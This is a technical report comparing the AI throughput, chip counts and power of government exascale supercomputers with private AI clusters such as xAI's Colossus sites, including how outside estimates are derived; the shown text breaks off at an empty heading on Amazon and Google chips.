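# Government exascale supercomputers and private AI clusters compared in AI throughput

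## The machines and the units in which they are compared

An exascale supercomputer performs at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second on numbers with about sixteen significant digits. The TOP500, which ranks computers twice a year by their speed on a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL), lists five such machines. Public research centres run all five, mostly for scientific simulation. Companies that develop AI also build very large computers, often from closely related chips, but they want many more operations per second on much less precise numbers.

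A machine can therefore lead on one measure and trail on the other. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, remained the fastest US machine on the TOP500 list of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, as of March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the speed of Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual yardstick for AI training. The ranking and the estimate don't contradict each other because they count different operations.

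Three of the five public machines belong to the US Department of Energy. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gets most of its speed from graphics processors (GPUs) made by AMD. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, uses Intel GPUs. El Capitan also uses AMD chips and belongs to the part of the department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. JUPITER, the first European machine of this class, is a system of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany operates it, and it uses Nvidia chips. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, took first place in June 2026. Unlike the other four, it has a CPU-only design, which TOP500 (2026) describes as using general-purpose processors with 304 cores each and no separate accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do many operations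 in parallel).

A private AI cluster is a company's own collection of accelerators, often tens of thousands or more, on a fast shared network. Companies use these clusters to train AI models and run them for customers, and some rent out capacity as a cloud service. For example, xAI trained Grok-3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The boundaries of a cluster are less obvious than those of a supercomputer that a laboratory buys and installs as a single system. Pilz and colleagues count all the AI chips on one contiguous campus as one machine. They do this even where the network may be too weak for efficient training, reasoning that an owner can upgrade it for roughly 10–20% of the system's cost. The campus boundary is a working convention, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses.

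### Number formats

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the size, and a fraction that holds the digits. The number of exponent bits determines a format's range, and the number of fraction bits determines its precision. Double precision, or FP64, has 1 sign bit, 11 exponent bits and 52 fraction bits, giving a relative precision of 2.22 × 10^-16, according to the survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024). Shorter formats have fewer exponent and fraction bits. The table shows the value of π as stored in each format.

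| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | π as stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.140625 |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |

The two 16-bit formats round π to the same value only by coincidence. Near π, FP16 values are 1/512 apart, while BF16 values are 1/64 apart. BF16, which Google developed for machine learning, is less precise but has a wider range, reaching about 3 × 10^38, while FP16 stops at 65,504. The two 8-bit formats also differ in how they balance precision and range, but with fewer bits. FP4, the shortest format now in use for AI, has only sixteen bit patterns, so in practice each small block of FP4 numbers shares a separate scale factor.

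Simulation usually needs the long format because its errors build on one another. A model of weather or burning fuel advances in small time steps, each adding a small change to a much larger quantity. In FP16, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a program could add 1 a million times without changing the total. The same thing happens in FP64, but only at about nine quadrillion. Researchers have carefully moved parts of some simulations to shorter formats, but *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) notes that many scientific fields depend on high precision for valid results.

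Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error. The program adjusts billions of parameters a little at a time, and it works out each adjustment from a small random sample of the data, so the adjustments are noisy even before rounding. Many slightly different sets of parameters also predict about equally well, so no parameter has to be accurate to eight digits. Rounding can still cause problems, for example in long sums, so training programs commonly multiply in a short format and keep running totals in a longer one. In Nvidia's H100, a chip used in many AI clusters, a feature called the transformer engine switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer and rescales the numbers to fit.

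### Matrix units and the many speeds of one chip

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third whose entries are sums of products. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition at a time. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two small grids in one step, so it uses each number it fetches in several multiplications. The first tensor cores multiplied 4×4 matrices in FP16 and summed the products in 32 bits, according to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*. Each step involved 64 multiplications and 64 additions, including the additions to a running total. According to Nvidia's preliminary figures (2022), the H100's ordinary units reach 120 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) in FP16, and its tensor cores reach 1,000.

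Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles this speed. The wiring and memory that feed a matrix unit move a fixed number of bits in each clock cycle, so they deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The multiplying circuits shrink even faster, because their size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Twice as many therefore fit easily in the same space, and the supply of data tends to limit the gain to about two. The H100's speed exactly doubles from 16 to 8 bits, but its tensor cores are nearly fifteen times faster at 16 bits than at 64, where two halvings would predict a factor of four. The size of that gain depends on how much circuitry the designer devotes to each format.

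Counting sparsity doubles the H100's advertised throughput. If two of every four neighbouring parameters in a network are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. A program gains from this only if someone has first set half of the network's parameters to zero in that pattern, and large training runs ordinarily use dense matrices, which lack these zeros.

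The current specification page from Nvidia gives one figure per format, and for the short formats it is the sparse one, behind an asterisk. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its own cluster, reproduces the same figures for its users and adds that the values without sparsity are half. For the version of the chip that large clusters use, the honest answers to "how many teraflop/s?" are these:

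| Arithmetic on one H100 | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| FP4 | not supported | not supported |

The largest entry is 116 times the smallest. The figure 1,979 teraflop/s appears twice, once for sparse 16-bit arithmetic and once for dense 8-bit arithmetic, so it is ambiguous without a label. Later Nvidia chips add FP4, which has a still higher advertised figure.

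The word "exaflop" is especially ambiguous because it can refer to arithmetic at different precisions. In its 2022 announcement, Nvidia said a group of 256 H100s would provide one exaflop of "FP8 sparse AI compute". That figure is correct as a theoretical peak, but the same chips have a double-precision peak of about 17 petaflop/s, less than 2% of what makes a machine exascale in the TOP500's sense. A peak of one exaflop/s requires about 253 H100s in sparse FP8, about 1,010 in dense 16-bit arithmetic and about 14,900 in FP64.

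### Peak throughput, delivered throughput and power

The figures in the table above are peak throughput, the maximum per chip stated by the maker. A whole machine's peak is that figure multiplied by its number of chips. Real programs run below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The speed a program achieves is its delivered throughput, and its utilisation is delivered throughput divided by peak throughput.

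Peak and measured performance can rank machines differently. In the TOP500's June 2026 figures, El Capitan has a higher double-precision peak than LineShine, 2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74. LineShine leads the list because it reached 2.20 exaflop/s on the HPL test, 80% of its peak, while El Capitan reached 1.81 exaflop/s, 64% of its peak.

AI training generally runs at lower utilisation. When Pilz and colleagues estimate the cluster size needed for a known training run, they assume 40%, at which an H100 delivers about 400 of its 989 teraflop/s. The gap between that 40% and El Capitan's 64% does not show that companies waste more of their hardware, because the 40% is a share of a 16-bit peak and the 64% is a share of a much lower FP64 peak. HPL is also an unusually regular problem that keeps chips busy. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* points out that many real scientific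 programs spend their time waiting on memory or the network. Faster arithmetic does little for those programs.

Software also affects how useful a chip is for training. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite a higher theoretical speed. Peak figures for Frontier and El Capitan, which both use AMD accelerators, should therefore be treated with some caution, although the assessment dates from 2024 and the software may have improved since. Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a finished model for users, which often depends more on memory. On some such tasks, Nvidia's H20 performs about as well as the H100 despite having a seventh of its raw computing power.

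Power figures depend on how much equipment they include. An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. Pilz and colleagues multiply this by 2.03 to include the processors, network equipment and storage in its server, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The building needs more power for cooling and loses some in converting the supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of site power to IT power, averaged 1.14 in specialised AI data centres in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues use 1.10 for 2025. At that ratio, each H100 accounts for nearly 1.6 kilowatts of site power, more than twice the chip's specified power.

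Operators of public and private machines tend to report power at different points along this chain. The TOP500 lists the average draw while the benchmark runs. Among supercomputers with both figures available, Pilz and colleagues found that peak demand was about 1.5 times that average. A machine listed at 20 megawatts would therefore need about 30 megawatts of IT power at its peak and, with a PUE of 1.10, about 33 for the site. If a company reported site capacity for an identical machine, that machine would appear to need about 65% more power than the one in the TOP500. Companies that publish a power figure do not always make clear whether it covers only the computing equipment or the whole site. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and the rest of the figures are estimates based on the number and type of chips.

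### The common measure

From here on, AI throughput means dense peak throughput in a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16, and this report labels figures in any other format. Where it is clear from the source, the report also notes whether a power figure covers the computing equipment or the whole site.

The choice of 16 bits follows Pilz and colleagues, whose reasons are mainly practical. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have since begun moving to 8-bit, but they seldom say which format they used for a given model. A 16-bit figure exists for 92% of the systems in that analysis. Using each machine's best figure in any format would overstate the training performance of chips that offered 8-bit arithmetic years before anyone trained with it on a large scale. The 16-bit comparison leaves out whatever companies have gained from FP8 and FP4. Since those gains go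 to newer chips, it favors older machines, if anything.

Many estimates of private clusters are given in H100-equivalents, a machine's throughput divided by that of a single H100. The unit makes it easy to add up different chips, but like raw throughput, it depends on the number format used. For one of their comparisons between countries, Pilz and colleagues take each system's rate in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit rate. An older accelerator that runs 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones then counts for half as much as it would on a 16-bit scale. In dense 16-bit terms, one H100-equivalent is 989 teraflop/s, so a thousand provide almost one exaflop/s of AI throughput.

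## Public exascale machines: throughput, chips and power from published specifications

Calculating the AI throughput of Frontier and El Capitan is almost as simple as multiplying the number of chips, which laboratories publish, by the speed of each chip, which chip makers publish. The calculation is harder for Aurora, JUPITER and LineShine. Aurora's chips run well below the speed that their design implies, the best-known figure for JUPITER counts operations that the hardware skips, and LineShine has no accelerators.

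### Frontier

Frontier consists of 9,856 nodes, which are separate computers on one fast network. Each node has four AMD MI250X accelerators, according to the *Frontier User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), so the machine has 39,424 accelerators. Each MI250X contains two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, so a program running on the whole machine would find 78,848 GPUs. AMD's per-chip speeds are for a whole MI250X and therefore apply to the count of 39,424.

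AMD's accelerator brochure lists the MI250X at 383 teraflop/s in both FP16 and BF16, with no higher figure for sparse matrices. Multiplying by Frontier's 39,424 MI250Xs gives 15.1 exaflop/s of AI throughput. OLCF recommends BF16 for training because the MI250X rounds the smallest FP16 values to zero, which keeps some models from converging.

Using numbers shorter than 16 bits does not raise Frontier's peak speed. AMD (2024) marks FP8 as unavailable on Frontier's MI250X chips. The MI250X does handle 8-bit integers, but at the same 383 trillion operations per second as 16-bit numbers, so switching to them would save memory without raising peak speed. The brochure also lists 383 for the MI250X in its FP4 row. This looks like a misprint, because AMD (2023), in slides for Frontier's users, gives matrix rates for only five formats: FP64, FP32, FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers. Even if the entry is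 correct, FP4 would be no faster than 16-bit formats.

Frontier is the oldest of the five machines. TOP500's *Frontier* entry lists its installation year as 2021, and ATPESC (2025), a supercomputing training programme, dates Frontier's first exascale HPL result to June 2022. Frontier's design therefore predates both the H100 and the general move to 8-bit training.

### El Capitan

El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, is AMD's next generation and combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package that shares 128 gigabytes of memory between them. In the data sheet, AMD (2025) gives 980.6 teraflop/s for dense FP16 and BF16 and 1,961.2 with sparsity. The dense figure is the product of the GPU's 228 compute units, the 2,048 16-bit matrix operations each unit performs per clock cycle, and the top clock speed of 2.1 billion cycles per second (2.1 GHz).

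The number of chips is less certain, because Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) has published two counts. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 MI300As, which matches the 11,136 four-chip nodes in 87 cabinets described in Lockwood's *El Capitan*. LLNL's *El Capitan* lists 46,080. TOP500 credits the machine with 11,340,000 cores, and if each chip counts as 252 cores (24 CPU cores plus 228 compute units), the benchmark ran on exactly 45,000 chips.

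These counts probably describe the machine at different times or with different nodes included. Each count comes with its own double-precision peak, and dividing the peak by the count gives 62.7 teraflop/s per chip in all three cases, so the sources differ only in the number of chips. The benchmark run used more than 44,544 chips, so the lowest count can't be the machine's present size.

For AI throughput the choice hardly matters:

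44,544 chips × 980.6 teraflop/s = 43.7 exaflop/s

With 46,080 chips the result is 45.2 exaflop/s, about 3% more. Either way the usual estimate of about 44 exaflop/s holds up.

El Capitan has only 13% more accelerators than Frontier at the lower count, but 2.9 times the AI throughput. Nearly all of the difference comes from its newer chip. El Capitan's MI300A is 2.6 times as fast as Frontier's MI250X at 16-bit precision, while its ordinary units are 28% faster at double precision. The MI300A also supports FP8 at 1,961.2 teraflop/s without sparsity, which gives El Capitan a dense FP8 peak of 87 exaflop/s. The chip does not support FP4, which AMD's brochure shows arriving with the later MI350 series.

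Few programs run on the whole machine. LLNL limits ordinary batch jobs to 4,150 nodes for 24 hours, and users who want more must request dedicated time. A job at that limit uses 16,600 chips with a combined 16-bit peak of about 16 exaflop/s, slightly more than all of Frontier.

### Aurora's nominal and real speed

Aurora has the most accelerators of any public machine, with 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max chips, six in each of 10,624 nodes. In May 2024 Intel announced it under the headline *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI* (2024). The chip's design suggests that Aurora should still be ahead, although the headline could have become out of date when El Capitan entered the TOP500 that November.

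The system paper *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that each GPU has 128 cores, each with eight matrix units that are 4,096 bits wide. A unit of that width takes 256 16-bit numbers at a time and performs one multiplication and one addition for each, or 512 operations per clock cycle. At the maximum clock of 1.6 GHz, each GPU would reach 839 teraflop/s, and 63,744 of them would reach 53.5 exaflop/s, 22% more than El Capitan.

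Some of this speed is unavailable because some matrix units are switched off. Chip makers often do this with large chips so that a small defect does not make the whole chip useless. The *Aurora Machine Overview* from ALCF, the Argonne facility that runs the machine, lists 448 active matrix units out of 512 in each half of the GPU. This lowers the nominal speed by an eighth, to 734 teraflop/s per GPU and 46.8 exaflop/s for the machine. Aurora would still be slightly ahead.

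The limit on electrical power causes the larger loss. Allen and colleagues explain that the 1.6 GHz clock is a maximum, which the system lowers to stay within a power limit. An Aurora node can draw 4 kilowatts continuously. Six GPUs at their sustained design power of 500 watts each, plus two busy CPUs at about 350 watts each, already use 3.7 kilowatts, which leaves little power to run the GPUs faster.

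Published speeds fit this explanation well. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained on Aurora, gives the GPU's 16-bit peak as 458 teraflop/s. The 896 active matrix units would deliver almost exactly that at 1.0 GHz, so the stated peak already seems to be based on a reduced clock. Allen and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on the GPUs then available and measured a median of about 420 teraflop/s.

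Double precision shows a similar loss. On paper the full GPU would perform 52 teraflop/s in FP64, but *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) gives a peak of 29.7, and Allen and colleagues measured 29.2. In 32-bit arithmetic they measured 44 teraflop/s, which is 96% of what the active units could do at the full 1.6 GHz. This suggests that power is the limit, since another cause, such as slow memory or immature software, would probably have slowed the lighter 32-bit work too. None of these sources reports the clock speed during the tests, so the 1.0 GHz figure is an inference.

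For the whole machine, 458 teraflop/s per GPU gives 29.2 exaflop/s, and the measured 420 gives 26.8. Both are far below El Capitan's 43.7.

This comparison is a little unfair to Aurora, because AMD calculates the MI300A's peak at its top clock speed, and El Capitan's chips may also slow down under heavy matrix work. However, they would have to drop to 61% of their nominal speed to match Aurora's measured rate. El Capitan also scored higher on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, at 16.7 exaflop/s. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 exaflop/s for Aurora on 9,500 of its nodes, which would scale to only about 13 on all 10,624. El Capitan is therefore very likely the faster AI machine, since Aurora would lead only at a clock speed that its power supply does not seem to allow.

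Aurora's GPU doesn't support FP8 or FP4 either. Besides the two 16-bit formats, its matrix units accept TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. Unlike Frontier's GPU, it runs faster with 8-bit integers, at a measured 854 trillion operations per second, about twice its 16-bit rate. This helps somewhat with running trained models, which often tolerate integer arithmetic, but is less useful for training.

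Aurora opened slowly. Application teams first got access in late 2023, the machine passed one exaflop/s on HPL in May 2024, and general users got access in the first quarter of 2025.

### JUPITER and its advertised "AI exaflops"

The TOP500 lists JUPITER's Booster, a module of about 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 superchips each. A GH200 joins a 72-core Arm CPU to a GPU, which von St. Vieth (2025) identifies in *JUPITER* as an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. Many private AI clusters use accelerators of the same family, so JUPITER is the easiest public machine to compare with them. At the H100's dense rate of 989 teraflop/s, 24,000 superchips have an AI throughput of 23.7 exaflop/s.

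Published figures for JUPITER's AI performance range from more than 40 exaflop/s to as much as 90. NVIDIA's account of the inauguration, *Now Live*, states that the machine "is expected to offer up to 90 exaflops of AI performance". The launch announcement in insideHPC, *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025), gives more than 40 exaflop/s in AI applications. An earlier set of slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre lists more than 70 exaflop/s in FP8, and a later set from the centre (2025) lists more than 40, also in FP8.

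The H100's own specifications make some sense of this. For 24,000 chips, the possible peaks are:

- 23.7 exaflop/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic
- 47.5 exaflop/s in dense FP8
- 95 exaflop/s in sparse FP8

Nvidia does not state a format for its 90 exaflop/s, but only sparse FP8 reaches that rate. The earlier Jülich figure of 70 must also include sparsity, while the later figure of 40 fits dense FP8 at a somewhat lower clock. Peak throughput in sparse FP8 is four times that in dense 16-bit on the same chips.

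At 16-bit precision, JUPITER is a little over half as fast as El Capitan. Nvidia's figure of 90 exaflop/s for JUPITER is about four times the machine's 16-bit throughput, so it can't be compared directly with El Capitan's 16-bit figure of 44. AMD's data sheet has the same fourfold step, from 980.6 to 3,922.3 teraflop/s, and LLNL could call El Capitan a 175-exaflop AI machine if it advertised the way Nvidia does.

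Even 23.7 exaflop/s may be slightly too high for JUPITER's 16-bit peak. Its TOP500 entry implies a double-precision peak of about 52 teraflop/s per superchip, while an H100's tensor cores can reach 67. The list may assume a lower clock speed than Nvidia does for the H100, which would lower the 16-bit peak too. Like the H100, JUPITER's superchips support FP8 but not FP4, so none of the four accelerator machines can use the format behind the largest figures that Nvidia and AMD now advertise.

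### LineShine

LineShine reached the top of the TOP500 without any of these chips. It uses 304-core LX2 CPUs, whose cores are Arm-based according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026). Dividing the core count in its TOP500 entry by 304 gives exactly 45,360 processors. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) cites early reports that are consistent with this figure, describing around 47,000 CPUs in 92 cabinets and no foreign processors or accelerators.

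LineShine uses only CPUs, but its LX2 processors resemble GPUs in double-precision throughput. The machine's FP64 peak of 2.74 exaflop/s works out to 60 teraflop/s per processor, almost as much as the vector units of an MI300A (61.3) and about fifteen times as much as one of Aurora's Intel CPUs. To reach that speed, each core has to perform 128 double-precision operations per clock cycle, the same number AMD lists for one compute unit of its GPUs.

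LineShine's speed in low-precision formats is harder to establish. TOP500 gives no 16-bit peak, so the best public evidence is the machine's HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflop/s. Its low-precision peak must be at least that high. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) suggests that the processors have no dedicated low-precision hardware, because the score is only 3.6 times the HPL result.

If the LX2 doubles its speed each time the numbers halve in length, the machine's peak would be 5.5 exaflop/s in FP32 and 10.9 in 16-bit arithmetic. The HPL-MxP score falls between the two, as a fairly efficient 16-bit run would. If this rough estimate is right, the fastest machine on the HPL ranking has about a quarter of El Capitan's AI throughput. The true peak would be higher if the matrix units have extra 16-bit circuitry, which a single benchmark result cannot rule out.

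### Power and the machines side by side

Average power on the TOP500 list ranges from 15.8 megawatts for JUPITER to 42.2 for LineShine. Some other published figures are higher. ATPESC gives 29 megawatts for Frontier, against 24.6 on the list, and Lockwood gives a peak of 34.8 for El Capitan, against 29.7. Both exceed the listed average by less than a fifth, much less than the 50% that Pilz and colleagues found typical of supercomputers. Aurora's nodes alone could draw 42.5 megawatts if they all ran at their 4-kilowatt limit. Its listed 38.7 megawatts is for an HPL run that used 87% of the nodes.

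Newer chips do far more 16-bit work for the same electricity. El Capitan and JUPITER both have about 1.5 exaflop/s of AI throughput per megawatt of listed power, although El Capitan uses AMD chips and JUPITER uses Nvidia chips. Frontier has 0.6, and Aurora has between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on whether the idle nodes are counted. Aurora opened to general users after El Capitan was commissioned, so the year a machine enters service is a poor guide to how efficient its chips are.

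The listed double-precision peaks do not all count the same types of hardware. El Capitan's 62.7 teraflop/s per chip includes the MI300A's ordinary units and CPU cores but not its FP64 matrix units, which alone would give the machine 5.5 exaflop/s. Frontier's listed peak is also close to the total for its ordinary units. JUPITER's 52 teraflop/s per superchip is more than an H100's ordinary units and the attached CPU could supply together, so it must include the tensor cores. Aurora's GPUs do all their FP64 arithmetic in ordinary units, so this difference does not affect its peak. Counting AMD's matrix units would increase El Capitan's double-precision lead over JUPITER from a factor of 2.3 to more than four.

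Together, the four accelerator machines have about 172,000 accelerators and 112 exaflop/s of AI throughput, equivalent to 113,000 H100s. Their average accelerator therefore has about two-thirds of the throughput of an H100. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed, which implies that Colossus had roughly 200 exaflop/s in March 2025. The four public machines combined would have little more than half of that.

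TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems in November 2026, so the June figures for double precision (FP64) and power still apply. The table's FP64 and power figures come from the TOP500 list. Aurora's 16-bit figure uses the peak of 458 teraflop/s per GPU, and JUPITER's uses the H100's rate. All low-precision peaks are for dense arithmetic.

| Machine | Main chip | Number of chips | FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | FP8 peak (exaflop/s) | Average power on HPL (MW) | Start |
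|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 39,424 | 2.06 | 15.1 | not supported | 24.6 | first exascale result June 2022 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max 1550 | 63,744 | 1.98 | 29.2 | not supported | 38.7 | general users early 2025 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 44,544–46,080 | 2.82 | 43.7–45.2 | 87–90 | 29.7 | commissioned 2024 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | 1.23 | about 24 | about 47 | 15.8 | inaugurated September 2025 |
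| LineShine | LX2 (CPU) | 45,360 | 2.74 | perhaps 11 | unknown | 42.2 | first listed June 2026 |

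## Private AI clusters: what owners disclose and what outsiders estimate

Public laboratories publish how many chips their machines contain, but most companies give only round numbers or no figures at all. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, fills much of this gap with estimates for 99 AI data centres, which have a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026 at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Very large sites are hard to overlook, so the missing capacity is probably mostly in smaller sites and outside the United States, where coverage is thinner.

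The top-ranked AI data center changes often. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, first with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By 6 November the leader was New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, with 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which puts it first again.

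New Carlisle's lead depended on an estimated start date. In June, two of its eighteen buildings had roofs, but the equipment around them was unfinished. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. It adds four months for the unfinished equipment, which gives October. The power figures are uncertain too. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle, so the order of the top few sites is unreliable.

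### From cooling units to exaflop/s

Most large AI data centres produce so much heat that they need cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Air-quality permits list backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity. Companies sometimes disclose chips or megawatts in announcements and filings. Estimates of who bought which chips help identify the hardware inside. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold.

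Colossus 2 is a good test of the method because its owner later disclosed what the first phase contained. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the site had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough to support about 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. The model behind such figures estimates a chiller's capacity from its number of fans, using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then divides the total by a small overhead factor because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

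This first step has the largest measurement error. Based on the specifications alone, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, but the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI could check. That test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned the model on the same values.

The next step, from power to chips, requires knowing the type of chip. Each GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 servers draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. The rest of the server and the shared computing equipment multiply this by about 1.74, so each GPU accounts for 2.09 kilowatts of IT power:

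200 megawatts ÷ 2.09 kilowatts = about 96,000 GPUs

The last step multiplies the number of GPUs by 2.5 petaflop/s, the dense 16-bit speed of each one, which gives 240 exaflop/s. This step adds almost no error if the chip has been identified correctly. If the building held H100s instead, the same 200 megawatts would support only about 140 exaflop/s, so misidentifying the chip can cause as much error as a poor estimate of the power.

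SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, disclosed the actual figures for this phase in the *S-1/A* it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing gives about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts. The estimate of 96,000 was 13% too low, possibly because more chillers arrived after the September image. The 110,000 processors must be individual GPUs, although a GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs. If they were modules, there would be 220,000 GPUs, and 210 megawatts would provide less than one kilowatt for each GPU and its share of the server, which is too little.

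Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The method can be very accurate when the equipment is correctly identified. For a Google building in Omaha, the estimate based on seven cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the same as the estimate based on the water flow in a permit.

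Estimates are also more reliable when independent sources agree. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch's analysts settled on 147. Estimates from SemiAnalysis are harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, while Epoch publishes its methods, but not in enough detail to show how it interprets the satellite images.

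Epoch reports throughput in H100-equivalents, based on dense 8-bit speed. Nvidia's B200 and B300, like the H100, do 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed, so a cluster of these chips has the same number of H100-equivalents at either precision. For Amazon's chips, the two numbers are only approximately equal.

### The two Colossus sites

Colossus 1 is unusually well documented. Musk has said it contains 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (H100s with more memory) and 30,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates its IT power at 340 megawatts. Its AI throughput is about 273 exaflop/s, six times El Capitan's. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, announced that it would get over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. The owner's and tenant's GPU counts roughly agree, and Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis reached a similar count of about 200,000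 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s.

For Colossus 2, the estimate of 946 megawatts comes mostly from the company's own numbers. SpaceX describes three phases:

- about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts
- 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts
- a planned expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s with over 400 megawatts

These add up to 830 megawatts. Epoch AI takes this to be the power of the GPU servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 946 megawatts. Epoch AI uses the satellite images mainly to check that the planned phase was running by June 2026. They show enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating equipment for about 900.

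The September ranking therefore depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power". If the company meant all the computing equipment, Colossus 2 had 830 megawatts, and New Carlisle was already ahead with an estimated 910 megawatts.

The 440,000 GPUs in these phases have an AI throughput of 1,100 exaflop/s, 25 times El Capitan's. The newer estimate is 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,460 exaflop/s, which would take about 580,000 GPUs at the same speed per chip.

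A separate count of the company's GPUs gives some support to the increase. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the additions would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million, which implies about 780,000 already in place. That is closer to the newer estimate of about 810,000 than to the earlier 670,000 for Colossus 1 and the three disclosed phases of Colossus 2, so some of the expansion had probably happened before Epoch's ranking reflected it.

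### Sites used by OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

The Abilene site belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,010 exaflop/s, from Nvidia B200s and B300s. That works out to about 400,000 GPUs. An earlier account by Epoch AI gave the same eight buildings 1.2 gigawatts when completed, a figure that includes cooling and other site equipment.

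Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has 636 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 769,000 H100s, about 760 exaflop/s. Microsoft discloses that the site uses GB200 servers but not how many. Dividing 636 megawatts by 2.09 kilowatts per GPU gives about 305,000 GPUs, and multiplying that by the speed of each GPU reproduces the estimated throughput exactly. The throughput estimate therefore has no support independent of the power estimate, and if the power estimate is 20% too high, so is the throughput estimate.

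Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, has almost the same throughput, at 770,000 H100-equivalents, and 676 megawatts of power. Meta mainly uses Nvidia GPUs. If those at Prometheus are the same generation as Microsoft's, it has about 300,000 of them.

### Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs

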